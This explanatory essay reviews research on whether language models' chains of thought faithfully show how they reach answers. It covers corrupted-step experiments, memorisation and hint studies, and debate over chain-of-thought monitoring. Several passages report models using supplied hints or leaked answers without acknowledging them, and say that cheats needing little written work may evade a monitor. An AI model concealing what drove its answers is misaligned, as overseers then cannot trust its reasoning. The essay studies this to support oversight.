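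The automatic labels are much less reliable at distinguishing between ignoring an error (silent bypass) and correcting it (self-correction). Agreement with the human labels fell to 76.0% when all three categories were used, mostly because cases of silent bypass were automatically labelled as self-correction. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions to the judging model.

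The human check also casts doubt on the 40.9% error-propagation rate for BIG-Bench Hard. The two people reviewed 35 continuations that the scoring program had labeled as error propagation, and judged that 40% had ignored the error and answered correctly. The program had misread answers that were words or option letters. If 40% of all the benchmark's error-propagation labels are wrong, the true rate is about 25%, barely above MMLU's 22.3%. In a small random sample, the human labels gave rates of 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K. The multistep arithmetic result should be more reliable because its answers are whole numbers, though the human check didn't cover the numerical corruptions in that task.

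So the contrast between easy and hard problems holds up, but it rests mainly on the MMLU subjects and the arithmetic.

### Why would a model ignore a mistake?

Gemma hardly needed its written steps on GSM8K, so it could have either remembered the answers or computed them without those steps. GSM8K is an old public test, and contamination is likely. But the original problem stays in the prompt, so a model that reads "5 + 7 = 12" can still take the correct number, 3, from the problem and add it to 5. For an easy sum, it can do this without writing anything. A model might also correct the mistake without mentioning it.

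Other steps can also make up for the corrupted one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering only one step had too little effect to show what that step did. The researchers attributed this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps. Jia and Mu's method removes the later steps but leaves the earlier ones.

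In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the recall explanation by starting a model's reasoning with an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and letting the model continue. On GSM8K, three distilled R1 models carried the mistake to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. In one case, the reasoning ended with $20 and the final answer was $18. The models explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases.

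The same thing happened with new, unpublished problems in the style of GSM8K, so stored answers can't be the whole explanation. It also happened when Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. They conclude that the models have a hidden ability to detect errors. "Hidden" may be too strong, because these models often write a new explanation after their reasoning, and the correct sum could appear there.

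The models recovered from their own mistakes much less often. When their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion without interference, the same three models gave the right final answer only about 7% to 11% of the time, based on the published counts. This makes sense if models mostly make mistakes on problems they can't do, since the researchers planted mistakes in problems of every kind. A corrupted-step test may therefore overstate how well a model recovers from its own mistakes.

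Silent and open recovery also seem to be different processes, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), changes that made models more likely to recover openly from an error made them less likely to recover silently, and vice versa.

A problem's difficulty is also hard to separate from the model's exposure to it in training. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching the right answer, and counted a step as consequential if it made a lasting difference of at least 0.1. Responses to AIME competition problems almost always had a consequential step, while responses to GSM8K and MATH-500 had one less often. But GSM8K and MATH-500 problems are easier and also more likely to be in the training data, so this pattern would appear whether the models remembered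 the answers or found the problems easy.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) argues that a corruption study should first ask the model the question with no chain of thought. This control would narrow down the explanations for why a corrupted step leaves the answer unchanged. If the model answers just as well without the chain, the unchanged answer doesn't show how it uses the chain. Changing the numbers in the question would then help to tell whether the model recalls the answer or computes it without writing out the steps. If the model can't answer without the chain but still recovers from the corruption, it probably checked its work or used the other steps.

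### When changing the text does change the answer

Following a corrupted step isn't proof of computation either. The MMLU subject with the highest rate of error propagation in Jia and Mu's experiment was global facts, at 53.7%. A model can hardly work out most facts about the world from the question, so it has to recall them. If its memory is weak, a confident false claim may be enough to override it. (This figure comes from only 54 continuations.)

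Small models also readily copy an answer. Garcia gave models ready-made solutions to GSM8K problems and varied both the reasoning and the final line, "The answer is X". The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-3B then answered correctly.

| | Right final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The final line, which stated the answer, affected accuracy far more than the reasoning did. Corrupting the last third of the original solutions cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, but with the answer line removed, the same corruption cut it only from 96% to 92%. An evaluator who didn't know about the answer line might have concluded that the last third contained the most important reasoning.

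The effect shrinks in larger models. Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong final line only 1% of the time. Jia and Mu's method mostly avoids the problem because it cuts off the end of the chain, but some of the false claims it uses state a wrong answer outright.

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) changed the internal states of three distilled R1 models instead of their text. They ran a model on each of two questions, such as "Does a pentagon have 5 or 6 sides?" and the same question about a hexagon, then copied the hidden state for one reasoning token from one run into the other. When that token carried the answer, the swap moved the model's preference up to about halfway from one answer to the other. In the middle layers, the information seemed to pass from the reasoning to the tokens just before the final answer.

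The experiment shows that these models use what they have written, and Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that reasoning feeds into the answer. But the token came from the end of the reasoning, where the model had just stated its conclusion, so the final answer could depend on that token even if none of the earlier steps had mattered. A model also presumably recalls how many sides a pentagon has, so the written text can affect an answer that the model originally got from memory.

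Written reasoning is more likely to determine the answer when each step depends on the one before. Li and colleagues took the steps their method had flagged in each response and replaced them with flagged steps from other responses. Overall, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems with unusual words and closely linked steps, where it fell by 8.8 points.

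### Chains of thought and people's reports

A model may give a wrong account of how it got its answer, like someone who counts so fast that she doesn't notice she is counting and says she remembered the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares models' unfaithful explanations to human rationalisation, in which people invent plausible reasons for what they did.

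Psychologists trust people's reports more when they collect them right after each problem, avoid leading instructions and find that the reports match other evidence. In Rickard's study, for example, participants' response times fitted the strategies they reported. A model's account also deserves trust when other evidence supports it. If a model's answer of 1,081 depends on the 940 and 141 it wrote first, then changing 940 to 950 should change the answer, and the model should do worse when it can't write out its steps.

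Training can change what a model reports about its reasoning. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They rewarded models for reporting when a cue had changed their answer and for not attributing the answer to the cue when it hadn't. The training didn't discourage models from following the cues. It raised a monitor's score for detecting the cues' influence by 35 points, but the improvement didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer.

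Unlike a chain of thought, a person's report of her strategy usually comes after she has answered, so it can't have helped her find that answer. A chain of thought comes first and feeds back into the model, which makes it more like working on paper, where someone who writes 131 instead of 141 may use the wrong number in the sum and get 1,071. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition, which it gave after answering, is much closer to the reports psychologists ask people for.

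This feedback makes chains of thought easier to test than human reports. Researchers can edit a step, restart the model from that point and repeat the experiment many times, but they can't edit a person's memory of a calculation and have her redo it from there. The feedback also means that a false reason the model makes up can influence its later answer, unlike a reason a person makes up after she has answered.

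### What is the text worth to someone checking a model?

Barez and colleagues would rely on a chain of thought only if its steps are sound, affect the answer, and include everything important that affected it. They argue that a step is irrelevant as a justification if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. Most of Gemma's steps on GSM8K would fail this test. Barez and colleagues still think the text is useful for communication, but want researchers to verify it by other means before treating it as an explanation.

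Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put an answer into the prompt as a hint and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave ten reasoning models the correct answers to 158 tricky problems. Average accuracy rose from 28% to 85%, but the models cited the supplied answer only about 20% of the time. However, the researchers couldn't see the full reasoning of the OpenAI and Gemini models, which may have mentioned the supplied answer.

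*Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that hints also make the written reasoning matter less. Responses typically had at least one step that affected the answer, but when the model was given a hint, most had none, and even the steps that mentioned the hint made no difference. A model given the answer is in much the same position as one that has recalled it, so the reasoning it writes next has little effect on its answer.

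Jia and Mu see a problem with both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, the written reasoning doesn't determine the answer, so reading it reveals little. On hard tasks, the model follows mistakes in its reasoning to a wrong answer before anyone can step in. This second worry seems overstated, because a reader has a chance to find the mistake in the text, and a developer can hold back the answer until a monitor has read the reasoning. The worry is more serious for a model that takes actions while it reasons.

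The opposing view is that the tests in which chains of thought look least faithful use tasks that models can do without writing anything. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. According to its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. Arav Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but almost never did this when the hints took computation to use.

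Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that this happens because a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. This is only an apparent counterexample to METR's argument, which applies when a model needs written work to use the hint. Copying "B" from a leaked answer key takes no written work, however hard the question is, while decoding an encrypted key might take a page. Someone who wants to catch a model cheating therefore has to consider how much work the cheating takes rather than how hard the question is.

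The two sides also expect different things from the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues want a complete explanation, while METR asks only whether the reasoning reveals the behaviour. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* similarly argues that an early hint study by Miles Turpin and colleagues refuted only the simple picture in which the question affects the answer solely through the written reasoning. The reasoning can still be one of several influences on the answer.

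Written reasoning can be informative even when it doesn't determine the answer. Hase and Potts test this by checking whether a second model predicts the first model's answer to a changed question better when it can read the reasoning. "I remember this one" would pass if it led the second model to expect the first to struggle with 48 × 23. The sceptics' best argument is that further training could make such text misleading without making the model's answers less accurate. By contrast, a model that needs its written steps would do worse if they stopped containing the right information.

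METR's view is therefore stronger for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and the sceptics are right to distrust the text on tasks that it can. But which tasks need written reasoning depends on the model. METR tested the models of 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra can do much more without writing, so their text may show no sign that they used a clue, even one that earlier models needed a page of reasoning to use.
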